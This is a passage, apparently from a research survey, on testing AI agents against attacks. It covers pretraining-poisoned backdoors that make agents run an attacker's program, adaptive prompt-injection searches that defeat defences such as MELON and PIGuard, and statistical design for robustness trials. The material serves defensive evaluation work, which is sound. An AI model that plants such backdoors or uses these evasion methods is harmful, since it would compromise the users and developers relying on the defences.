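In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through the whole process of building a language-model agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer: example conversations, human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

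The experiment compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was a type of ordinary file path that contains a company's name. Users at that company would type such paths themselves, so the trigger would reach the agent's observations without the attacker needing any access to the finished agent.

The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the malicious command, averaged over three seeds.

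| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file paths in the test had not appeared in the poisoned data. Paths that had appeared gave almost the same result, so the models had learned the general pattern.

These figures are for documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoned traces, which are invented conversations in which an agent encounters the trigger and runs the command. For the largest model, the traces achieved only 3.2% with file paths and 0.0% with the rare string. One possible reason is that later training on clean conversations overwrites a learned response more easily than learned information about how a system works. The traces were also in the wrong conversation format, because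 the attacker didn't know which one the developer would use. An attacker who could add traces to the fine-tuning data, where the format is known, might do much better. Earlier researchers planted backdoors in agents that way.

Testing just after pretraining would have missed the backdoor. Its success rate was low at that stage because the models hadn't yet learned to hold a conversation. The rate rose once they learned the format, and stayed about the same through preference training. A set of standard ability benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor either, since the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

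Hu and colleagues ran the control that the SleeperNets tables lack. Clean models shown the triggers never produced the command, and poisoned models without the trigger produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on matched tasks. That figure is per sample, while the success rates are measured over 32 tries. At 0.06% per sample, up to 1.9% of prompts could produce the command at least once in 32 tries, which is close to the 2.1% success rate for the smallest model with the rare string. The contrast is clear for the larger models, but both rates should be measured over the same number of tries.

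The seeds made a large difference here too. The three runs with the largest model and the rare string averaged 10.5%, but one reached 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

### Share or count?

Measuring poison as a share of the training data or as a number of documents can lead to opposite conclusions about large models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* supports using the number, because it found that about 250 documents can make models of very different sizes produce gibberish. The experiment covered 72 models: eight combinations of model size and amount of clean text, each with three different numbers of poisoned documents, and three random seeds for each setup. Models of every size learned the backdoor at a similar point in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

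The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected it.

Yang and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, and the role of the clean data probably explains the difference. Clean web text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the backdoor. The added examples in the fine-tuning test were harmless requests, which teach the model nothing about harmful ones. But when an attacker wants to change a model's preferences in general, every honest label counteracts the change, so a larger dataset makes the attack harder.

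Even for backdoors, 250 documents are not always enough. Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose, 2,500 documents among the 100 billion tokens. These short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 longer documents that made models produce gibberish. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries. The exact figure is unreliable, because it comes from one seed and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Running a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and the backdoor had to survive three further stages of training that the 2025 experiments did not include.

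The two studies also varied model size differently. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same text, with the same number and share of poisoned examples, and the larger models were more vulnerable. In the 2025 experiments, the larger models generally had more clean text as well, and vulnerability stayed level. Larger models may learn better from a few examples, which could have offset some dilution from the extra clean text. However, halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference, so dilution can't have been strong.

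Testers who don't know whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset can compare four conditions. They put 100 poisoned examples into a dataset of 10,000 and into one of 100,000, then repeat this with 1,000. If success depends on the number, a given number of poisoned examples will have the same success rate in both datasets. If it depends on the share, 100 in 10,000 will match 1,000 in 100,000. Both amounts should lie on the steep part of the dose-response curve, because the test can't distinguish number from share if every condition gives 0% or 100% success.

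## Testing agents that have defences

To defend against prompt injection, a developer might filter the agent's email, repeat the user's request after each message, or retrain the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. Developers of control agents might smooth the sensor readings or train the agent against an attacker. Any defence changes how the agent responds to what it observes, so it is part of the agent model m, and the attacker should have to beat the agent and its defence together.

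Suppose a defence D processes each observation o before the policy receives it. The agent then acts according to π(u | D(o)), and a gradient attack has to raise J(D(o)) instead of J(o). If D rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack fails. The agent looks robust, but an attacker who may change a reading by up to 0.15 can still turn 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, into 0.64, which rounds to 0.6. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were none, then include the rounding when checking whether the attack works.

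### Replay, rerun and redesign

Papers on defences often treat three different tests as if they were the same:

- Replay: the tester uses stored attacks that somebody wrote before the defence existed.
- Rerun: the tester runs an existing search method again, this time on the defended agent.
- Redesign: the attacker studies the defence and changes the method to get around it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports results for three attacks on a defence called MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user's request, so MELON flags an attack. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, AgentDojo's standard injection succeeded 23% of the time. A search given no information about MELON reached 76%, because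 it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When the researchers added a description of MELON to the search, it produced injections that made an exception for summarising tasks, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Without MELON, the standard injection used in the replay test succeeded 35% of the time, and the search used in the redesign test succeeded 100% of the time. MELON therefore appears to block a third of attacks in the replay test but only 5% in the redesign test.

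Knowing the defence can weaken an attack. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker the scores from PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences, and the reason each attempt had failed. The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% because it focused on passing the filter and wrote injections the agent no longer obeyed. As with white-box access, an attacker could ignore information that doesn't help, so the higher success rate is the one to report.

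### Twelve defences, then eight

The researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second* attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter text, and some, like MELON, rely on a hidden check. Most of the 12 protect against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks. For each one, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work:

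- A search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model's weights change as it learns what works. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- A gradient search, which they used on only one defence.
- A competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

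Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist injections had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The best single participant succeeded in only 75%.

These rates depend on the underlying model as well as the defence. Spotlighting, which puts markers around text to help the model separate instructions from data, made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded 100% of the time without it and 99% with it. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the rate from 75% to 47%. That drop is too large to be sampling error from 80 cases, though results also vary between repeated searches. The paper's conclusion that such defences add no robustness is therefore too strong for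 GPT-5 Mini, at least at 800 queries. The researchers expect that a larger query budget would defeat spotlighting there too.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier broken eight defences for tool-using agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Their attacker had full access to the weights of the agent and any detector, and used gradients to write text that would fool both. They tested 100 cases on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. A trained detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the new ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. The new attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence.

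Ordinary injections succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended Llama agent, less often than the optimised attacks did against the defended one. The defences can hardly have made the agent more vulnerable, so the rise must come from the stronger attack. Zhan and colleagues compare optimised attacks on defended agents with ordinary attacks on undefended ones. This shows that the defences can be beaten, but not whether they help. Measuring their benefit requires running an equally strong attack on the undefended agent.

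### More attempts or better ones?

A replay usually gets one attempt per case, while a search gets dozens or hundreds, so some of the gap between their results could come from the extra attempts rather than from adapting to the defence.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three language models by having them attack one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw every earlier reply, while the defending model started afresh each round. The table gives the share of 315 contests that the attackers won against each model.

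| Defending model | First round only | Up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Scoring only the first round would have made all three models look almost invulnerable. But an attack with a 1% chance of success, repeated independently 15 times, would succeed at least once in 14% of contests, so repetition alone could explain most of the rise for Gemini.

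Jain and colleagues tested whether adaptive attackers win because they learn from feedback or because they get more attempts. On three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none, so feedback was essential in those scenarios. For jailbreaks, however, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that ten adaptive turns did no better than ten independent repeats of the first turn. Since feedback does not always help, testers should compare adaptive attackers with attackers who get the same number of attempts without feedback.

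Jain and colleagues also replayed winning attacks, which worked again 67.2% of the time on the model they had beaten but only 11.8% of the time on the other two. They also tested adding a paragraph that told the model to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. This cut the attackers' wins from 110 to 70 out of 270. It stopped every attack based on forged authority in two scenarios, but attackers still extracted a secret password in 18 of 45 contests, the same number as before. The models only wrote answers and had no working tools, so the results show what an agent decides, not what it could carry out.

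Replays can also rank agents wrongly. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first replaying the original injections and then allowing up to 64 revised attempts. In the replay, injections succeeded about four times as often against Claude Sonnet 5 (2.05%) as against GPT-5.5 (0.49%). With revision, GPT-5.5 was hijacked about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 5 (65.23% and 30.66%). Kimi K2's rate rose from 0.59% in the replay to 95.41% with revision, the highest of the seven agents.

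### When only the best attacker succeeds

By late 2026, training had made some models very hard to hijack, even without separate defences. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its external defences switched off. The attacker consisted of 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a list of their best attempts. Each agent could query the target 20 times per scenario, for a total of 320 queries.

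Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, found no successful injections in 100 scenarios within 150 queries. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking itself, succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget. A developer with access only to the weaker attackers would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

Test results also depend on whether the attacker can learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, an attacker that started each scenario with no stored strategies succeeded in 65% of them within 150 queries. When it could save strategies that had worked, the rate was 95%. Many benchmarks reset the attacker for every test case, which would hide this difference.

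In these scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to test whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, separately from whether it recognises danger. The model might refuse more often if the action were obviously harmful, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often attackers could steal data.

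### Hardening Go programs

A robust agent should be easier to build in Go, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the programs already play far better than people. KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting a small share of its training games from positions that showed the attack. Wang and colleagues then retrained their adversary, using the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single V100 graphics processor (GPU-days), and it won 47% of its games against the hardened program.

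Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional network was causing the vulnerability. They trained new adversaries against each program, mostly starting from older adversaries.

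| Program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's total training, in GPU-days | As a share of the program's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |
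| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring attack. Given enough search, the program from the nine-round defence won well over 90% of games against every adversary it had trained against, but it had learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to the ring attack in the December 2023 version and led it to give away two stones. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

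Each total includes the training of any older adversary that the new one started from. Someone who already had the May 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 program. The percentage for the vision transformer is high because Tseng and colleagues trained that program for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the old adversary to attack it took 409.

The defences helped somewhat. The undefended program lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, more than any hardened program in the table. An adversary trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't improve it. Another adversary won 59% at 4,096 visits, so testing with the first alone would have made the program look nearly secure at that setting.

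### Filters and poisoned data

Tests of poisoning defences can make the same mistake. A common defence removes unusual examples from the training data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that such filters assume poison lies far from clean data, so an attacker can defeat them by placing poisoned examples close together or designing them to look ordinary.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed, for a spam classifier, how much it matters to test defences against attacks designed to get past them. Many existing attacks, designed without regard to filters, were ineffective once a filter was in place. Poison designed to pass the filters raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% when just 3% poisoned data was added.

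The false rewards in SleeperNets show how this could happen with an agent. In the earlier driving example, the attacker gave the agent a reward of −9.9 for driving on when the trigger was present. If normal rewards lie between −1 and 1, a filter could easily remove that step, and it would look perfect when tested against the standard attack. An attacker who knew about the filter would keep every false reward above −1 and poison more steps. This attack would probably be weaker, because the false rewards could no longer exactly cancel the future rewards, but measuring how much weaker would require new training runs. A learner that discards the most extreme rewards also needs to be tested against an attacker who knows about the defence.

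Some defences also look for only one kind of trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) planted backdoors in driving agents, using other vehicles' movements as the trigger. Existing defences for reinforcement-learning agents could not be applied because they search for a fixed patch in the image. Even perfect test results against patches would therefore not be evidence of protection against this attack.

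### What the defence costs

Defences can also stop the agent from doing useful work, so each robustness result should be reported with the same defended agent's clean performance. The table shows both for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using results from *The Attacker Moves Second*.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the standard injection | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
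| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

To compare defences, testers can plot each one as a point, with clean performance on the horizontal axis and success of the strongest attack on the vertical axis. A defence is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If a filter has an adjustable threshold, its settings form a curve, and testers have to rerun the attack at every setting.

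The choice of attack changes which defences are worth considering. With the standard injection, MELON dominates PIGuard, because both block every attack and MELON completes far more tasks. With the search, PIGuard stops more attacks than any other defence in the table, so neither of the two dominates the other. But PIGuard nearly halves the number of completed tasks, and some attacks may have failed only because it had removed information the agent needed.

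Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of runs with an attacker, v the value of a completed task and h the harm from a successful attack. Ignoring the user's tasks during attacks, the defence is worthwhile if

q · h · (fall in attack success) > (1 − q) · v · (fall in clean performance).

PIGuard lowers the attack search's success rate by 29 percentage points and the agent's performance without an attack by 35 points. If the harm from one successful attack equals the benefit of 100 completed tasks, PIGuard is worth using when more than about 1.2% of runs face an attacker this strong.

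How much a defence lowers clean performance also varies between environments. Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make, lowered it by at most 7 points in Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, two agents completed less than 7% of their tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

Defences can also reduce the normal performance of control agents. In *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a backdoor defence called Neural Cleanse cut an unpoisoned agent's average score in Breakout from 445 to 252. The Go program produced by nine rounds of attack and defence lost 66% of its games to the undefended program it started from when both used the same amount of search.

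### What a limited attacker can show

Few real attackers have 800 queries per target, a copy of the defence and hundreds of helpers. Ma and colleagues also object that attacks involving people are hard to reproduce. Their own attacker is much weaker, with six rounds of revision and no knowledge of the defence.

If an attacker this weak succeeds, the result is conclusive, because a stronger one could do the same. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every standard injection, but Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. In one case, the attacker wrote the injection as an ordinary-looking bill, with no sentence that resembled an instruction to the agent.

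If an attacker with a limited budget fails, the result shows that the defence is robust only up to that budget. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack, then failed. They would all have passed a 200-round test. Such a test may be enough for a system that locks users out after ten failed attempts, but not for one that anyone can query all day.

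Tests with a limited attacker can also show how much harder a defence makes an attack. In successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 13 queries to first succeed without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers for this reason, even though none of the filters tested stopped a determined attacker.

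A defence deserves more trust when its design explains why attacks fail. CaMeL uses one language model to write a program from the user's request alone, so rewording an injection can't add a new step to the program. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted data, and CaMeL checks where the arguments of each tool call came from. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it also reduced clean performance the most on four of the five models. Testers should still look for mistakes in its security rules, and for tasks where the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, because a program written in advance can't handle those without giving the document some control.

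## Laying out the trials and analysing the results

Each defence being tested adds another agent to the experiment, and every agent should face every attack in every environment. The number of trials therefore grows quickly, and the tester has to decide which combinations to run, how often to repeat them and how to summarise the results.

### Full and fractional layouts

Suppose a tester wants to poison three kinds of agent in four environments, using two attacks at four doses each. A full factorial layout tests every combination, so with ten seeds per combination it takes 3 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 960 training runs. If none of the four doses is zero, clean reference agents add another 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 runs.

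The same grid takes much less compute for evasion, because the tester can train 120 agents once and attack each of them in eight ways. A gradient attack then needs only test episodes for each of the 960 attacked conditions. Much of this saving disappears with learned attackers such as SA-RL, which must be trained separately against each victim.

A fractional factorial layout saves money by leaving out some of the cells, but the tester can then no longer tell some effects apart. Eight cells from Sakib and colleagues show how much this can matter. The last column marks four of them that a tester might choose as a half layout.

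| Model and position of the attack text | Banking | Slack | Cell in the half layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, tool output | 57.8% | 96.0% | Slack |
| GPT-4.1, tool description | 8.9% | 4.0% | Banking |
| Gemini-3-Flash, tool output | 5.6% | 20.0% | Banking |
| Gemini-3-Flash, tool description | 77.8% | 98.1% | Slack |

The half layout gives a misleading estimate of the suite's effect, even though each model, position and suite appears twice in its four cells. In those cells, attacks succeed 89.8 percentage points more often in Slack than in banking. The difference is 17.0 points over all eight cells, and in the four omitted cells attacks succeed 55.8 points less often in Slack. The estimate is misleading because the half layout's two Slack cells are the ones that place the text where each model is more vulnerable. The effect of the suite therefore can't be separated from the interaction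 between model and position, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

Fractional layouts work well when the interactions they mix up are small, but those between agents and attacks are often large, so cutting doses is usually a safer way to reduce the number of runs. With two doses in every cell and the other two in only one environment, the poisoning grid needs 600 runs instead of 960. The tester can no longer check whether the whole dose-response curve has the same shape in every environment, but can still compare every agent, attack and environment.

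Unplanned gaps are harder to interpret. *INFUSE* covers 26,220 attack runs without defences, but each task had between 12 and 19 models and between 314 and 742 runs. Some attacks also need injection points that some tasks lack. Since the task, its difficulty and the compatible attacks vary together, the results can't isolate the effect of giving an attacker more injection points.

### Training runs and episodes

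Replication means repeating a cell with new random draws, and the tester has to choose what to repeat. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between training runs, and σ_w the standard deviation between episodes of one trained agent. The variance of a mean over R training runs of n episodes each is

σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(Rn).

More episodes shrink only the second term. If σ_b is 15 points and σ_w is 30, the standard errors are as follows.

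| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 5.0 |

Going from three runs to ten reduces the standard error by 45%, while using ten times as many episodes per run reduces it by only 4%. With 40 episodes per run, the extra runs narrow the 95% interval even more, from about ±39 points to ±11, because a tester with three runs has to estimate the spread from only three numbers.

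To detect a difference Δ between two agents with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

training runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the run averages. In the example, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 40 runs of 40 episodes per agent. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain such calculations for reinforcement learning and warn that they can mislead when their assumptions fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning after a model's initial training. A gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points about a hundred. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs.

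Few experimenters do that many runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs were typical. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games already take over 1,000 GPU-days. Faster hardware hasn't solved the problem because experiments have grown along with it, as Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*.

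Using too few runs can produce convincing but false differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah with identical settings except for the random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, a standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that false differences can occur but not how often. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant on its own because the test within each run did not account for variation between runs.

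Even the calculated interval can be misleading with few runs. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 seeds on eight simulated control tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

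Evasion experiments benefit from pairing, in which the tester runs each trained agent with and without the attack, calculates how much its score drops, and averages the drops across agents. An agent that happened to train well tends to score higher in both conditions, so much of the variation between training runs cancels. Pairing is less reliable in poisoning experiments because the poisoned and clean agents come from different runs, and even a shared seed doesn't guarantee that they would have learned similarly without the poison.

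Learned attackers also need to be trained from several seeds. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), agents trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. Testing each agent only against the adversary it trained with would have made all of them look robust.

For a single finished language model, there may be no training runs to repeat. In that case, tasks replace runs in the formula, and attempts at one task replace episodes. One attempt on each of 1,000 tasks usually gives a better estimate of how the model will do on new tasks than 20 attempts on each of 50.

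### A regression for the whole grid

A regression can use every cell at once. If p is the probability that attack a succeeds against agent m in environment e, a suitable logistic model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + α_a + β_m + (αβ)_am + u_e + v_ea + w_em.

Here α_a and β_m are the main effects of the attack and the agent, and (αβ)_am is their interaction. The last three terms are random effects, assumed to be drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. They allow for some environments being more dangerous than others (u_e), some favouring particular attacks (v_ea), and some favouring particular agents (w_em). Leaving out v and w assumes that moving to another environment multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every agent and attack. If that is false, the intervals for comparisons between agents will be too narrow. When each agent has several training runs, each run also needs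 its own random effect. For returns, a linear model with the same terms replaces the log-odds model.

Analyses of language model tests often include random effects for individual tasks or prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a logistic model of this kind to jailbreak attempts, with an interaction between the target model and the type of prompt (text only, or text with images). The random effect for prompts has a standard deviation of 1.92 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.66 for participants, the people judging or making the attempts. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time on a typical prompt, it would succeed 63% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation easier and 3.5% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation harder. Treating attempts on the same prompt as independent would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in the results.

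Models with random effects can still leave most of the variation unexplained. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a model with random effects for target, template and type of risk accounts for about 10% of the variation in attack success. That model may describe average differences well, but it would poorly predict whether a particular attack works.

Robustness data often cover few environments and include cells with no successes. With only four environments, the estimated variance between them rests on four numbers, so it is usually better to treat them as a fixed list and limit the conclusion to those four. None of Sakib and colleagues' 403 attempts on GPT-5.4 through tool outputs succeeded, so an ordinary logistic regression with an interaction between model and position has no finite estimate for that cell. A prior or penalty that pulls extreme estimates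 towards zero makes the estimate finite, but the tester should check that the conclusions don't depend on how strong the prior or penalty is.

### Resampling whole agents

The tester can use the bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals without assuming a normal distribution. The tester draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recalculates the result, repeats this several thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95% of the recalculated results as the interval. Each draw must take a whole independent unit. If ten trained agents played 40 episodes each, the tester draws ten agents and keeps all the episodes of each, because drawing from the 400 episodes separately would hide the differences between agents.

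The width of an interval can depend heavily on the unit resampled. In Sakib and colleagues' results, a test of tool outputs alone would miss an average of 9.1 points of risk. Resampling individual combinations of model and suite gives an interval of 4.4 to 14.3 points for that average. Resampling whole models, each with its four suites, gives 1.6 to 21.1, about twice as wide. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about other models, since a model that is weak on tool descriptions in one suite is often weak on them in the rest.

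Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the training runs separately within each task and then combines the tasks. This method treats the tasks as fixed, so a claim about new environments requires resampling the environments too. In their tests on 26 Atari games, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. A single environment with three runs has only ten different bootstrap samples, so it is better to report the three results themselves.

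### Choosing a summary

An average over attacks estimates the damage from a known mixture of attackers. The worst case is more relevant when an attacker can choose the attack, but it is less stable because it depends on a single cell. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), three seeds of a robust training method had mean success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but their rates in the worst cell were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. A tester reporting the worst case therefore needs more runs than one reporting the average.

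Returns in different environments use different scales, and testers often divide the return under attack by the clean return. This fails when the clean return is near zero, as it is for an evenly matched Pong agent. A safer measure uses two fixed reference scores,

(Y − Y_low)/(Y_high − Y_low).

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so an agent whose score drops from 0.5 to −10 falls from 51% to 26% of that range. This measure also fails if the two reference scores are close together, for example when the upper one comes from an agent that barely beats random play. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on a set of 16 games, dividing by PPO's score let a few games dominate the mean. They recommended using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

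They also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is a good measure of typical performance because one lucky run can't dominate it, but in robustness tests it can hide the failures that matter. If eight of ten attacked agents score 90 and the other two score 20 and 10, the interquartile mean is 90, while the ordinary mean is 75.

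Conditional value at risk (CVaR), by contrast, averages only the worst results. For the worst fifth of these agents, it is 15. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses CVaR for the variation across training runs, which it separates from the variation across episodes of one finished policy. A low CVaR across runs means training sometimes produces a bad agent, which a developer might find and discard, while a low CVaR across episodes means the agent in use sometimes fails badly. Both estimates need plenty of data, since the worst fifth of ten runs is only two runs.

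Results at several attack budgets can be combined by averaging performance over the range of budgets, which means dividing the area under the budget curve by the width of the range. This average depends on where the range ends.

| Agent | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Average to budget 1 | Average to budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 95 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 65 |

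Agent A is better against weak attackers and agent B against strong ones, so the tester should choose the range of attack strengths in advance and publish the curve. The scale also needs a fixed reference. Tomilin and colleagues use a similar area to measure how quickly agents learn, and divide it by the best final return among the methods compared. As they note, this makes the score relative, and adding a better method would lower the other methods' scores.

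### The best of ten equal attacks

Suppose a tester tries ten attacks, each with a true success rate of 20%, and runs 50 trials of each. On average, the highest measured rate will be about 29% purely by chance, so reporting only that rate exaggerates the danger by almost half.

This can be corrected by rerunning the winning attack on fresh trials, where its expected rate is 20%. The standard error is still 5.7 percentage points with 50 new trials, so it makes sense to use a few trials per attack in the search and keep most of the trials for the final measurement. If the result is meant to generalise to new tasks, the fresh trials should also use new tasks, because the winning attack may be particularly suited to the tasks used to select it.

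Reporting the lowest performance under attack has the same bias. In one check, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* ran an attack with five random restarts, tested each over 30 episodes, and reported the lowest of the five success rates. If the agents' true success rate were 75% under every restart, the lowest measured rate would average about 66%. Choosing the most damaging restart within each episode is different, because an attacker who can compare restarts before acting really is stronger.

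Developers can make the opposite mistake by selecting their best agent. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing the best seed is a multiple-comparisons problem. Selection can also hide how unreliable a training method is. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), the best of 21 agents trained with an earlier robust method matched the best from a new method, but the earlier method's median agent was far less robust. The best agent may be the right one to deploy if fresh tests confirm its robustness, but its score doesn't represent the method's usual results.

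### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If task i has a success probability of pᵢ per attempt, and attempts are independent, the expected share of tasks that fall within N attempts is the average over tasks of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

Testers often estimate the share of tasks that k attempts would break by putting the average success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, instead of applying the formula to each task and averaging the results. Suppose half the tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 20% of the time. Ten attempts would break 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, or 45% overall, and no number of attempts could break more than 50%. Using the average rate of 10% gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. This method always overstates the result of repeated attempts when success rates differ between tasks, so testers need to record successes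 for each task.

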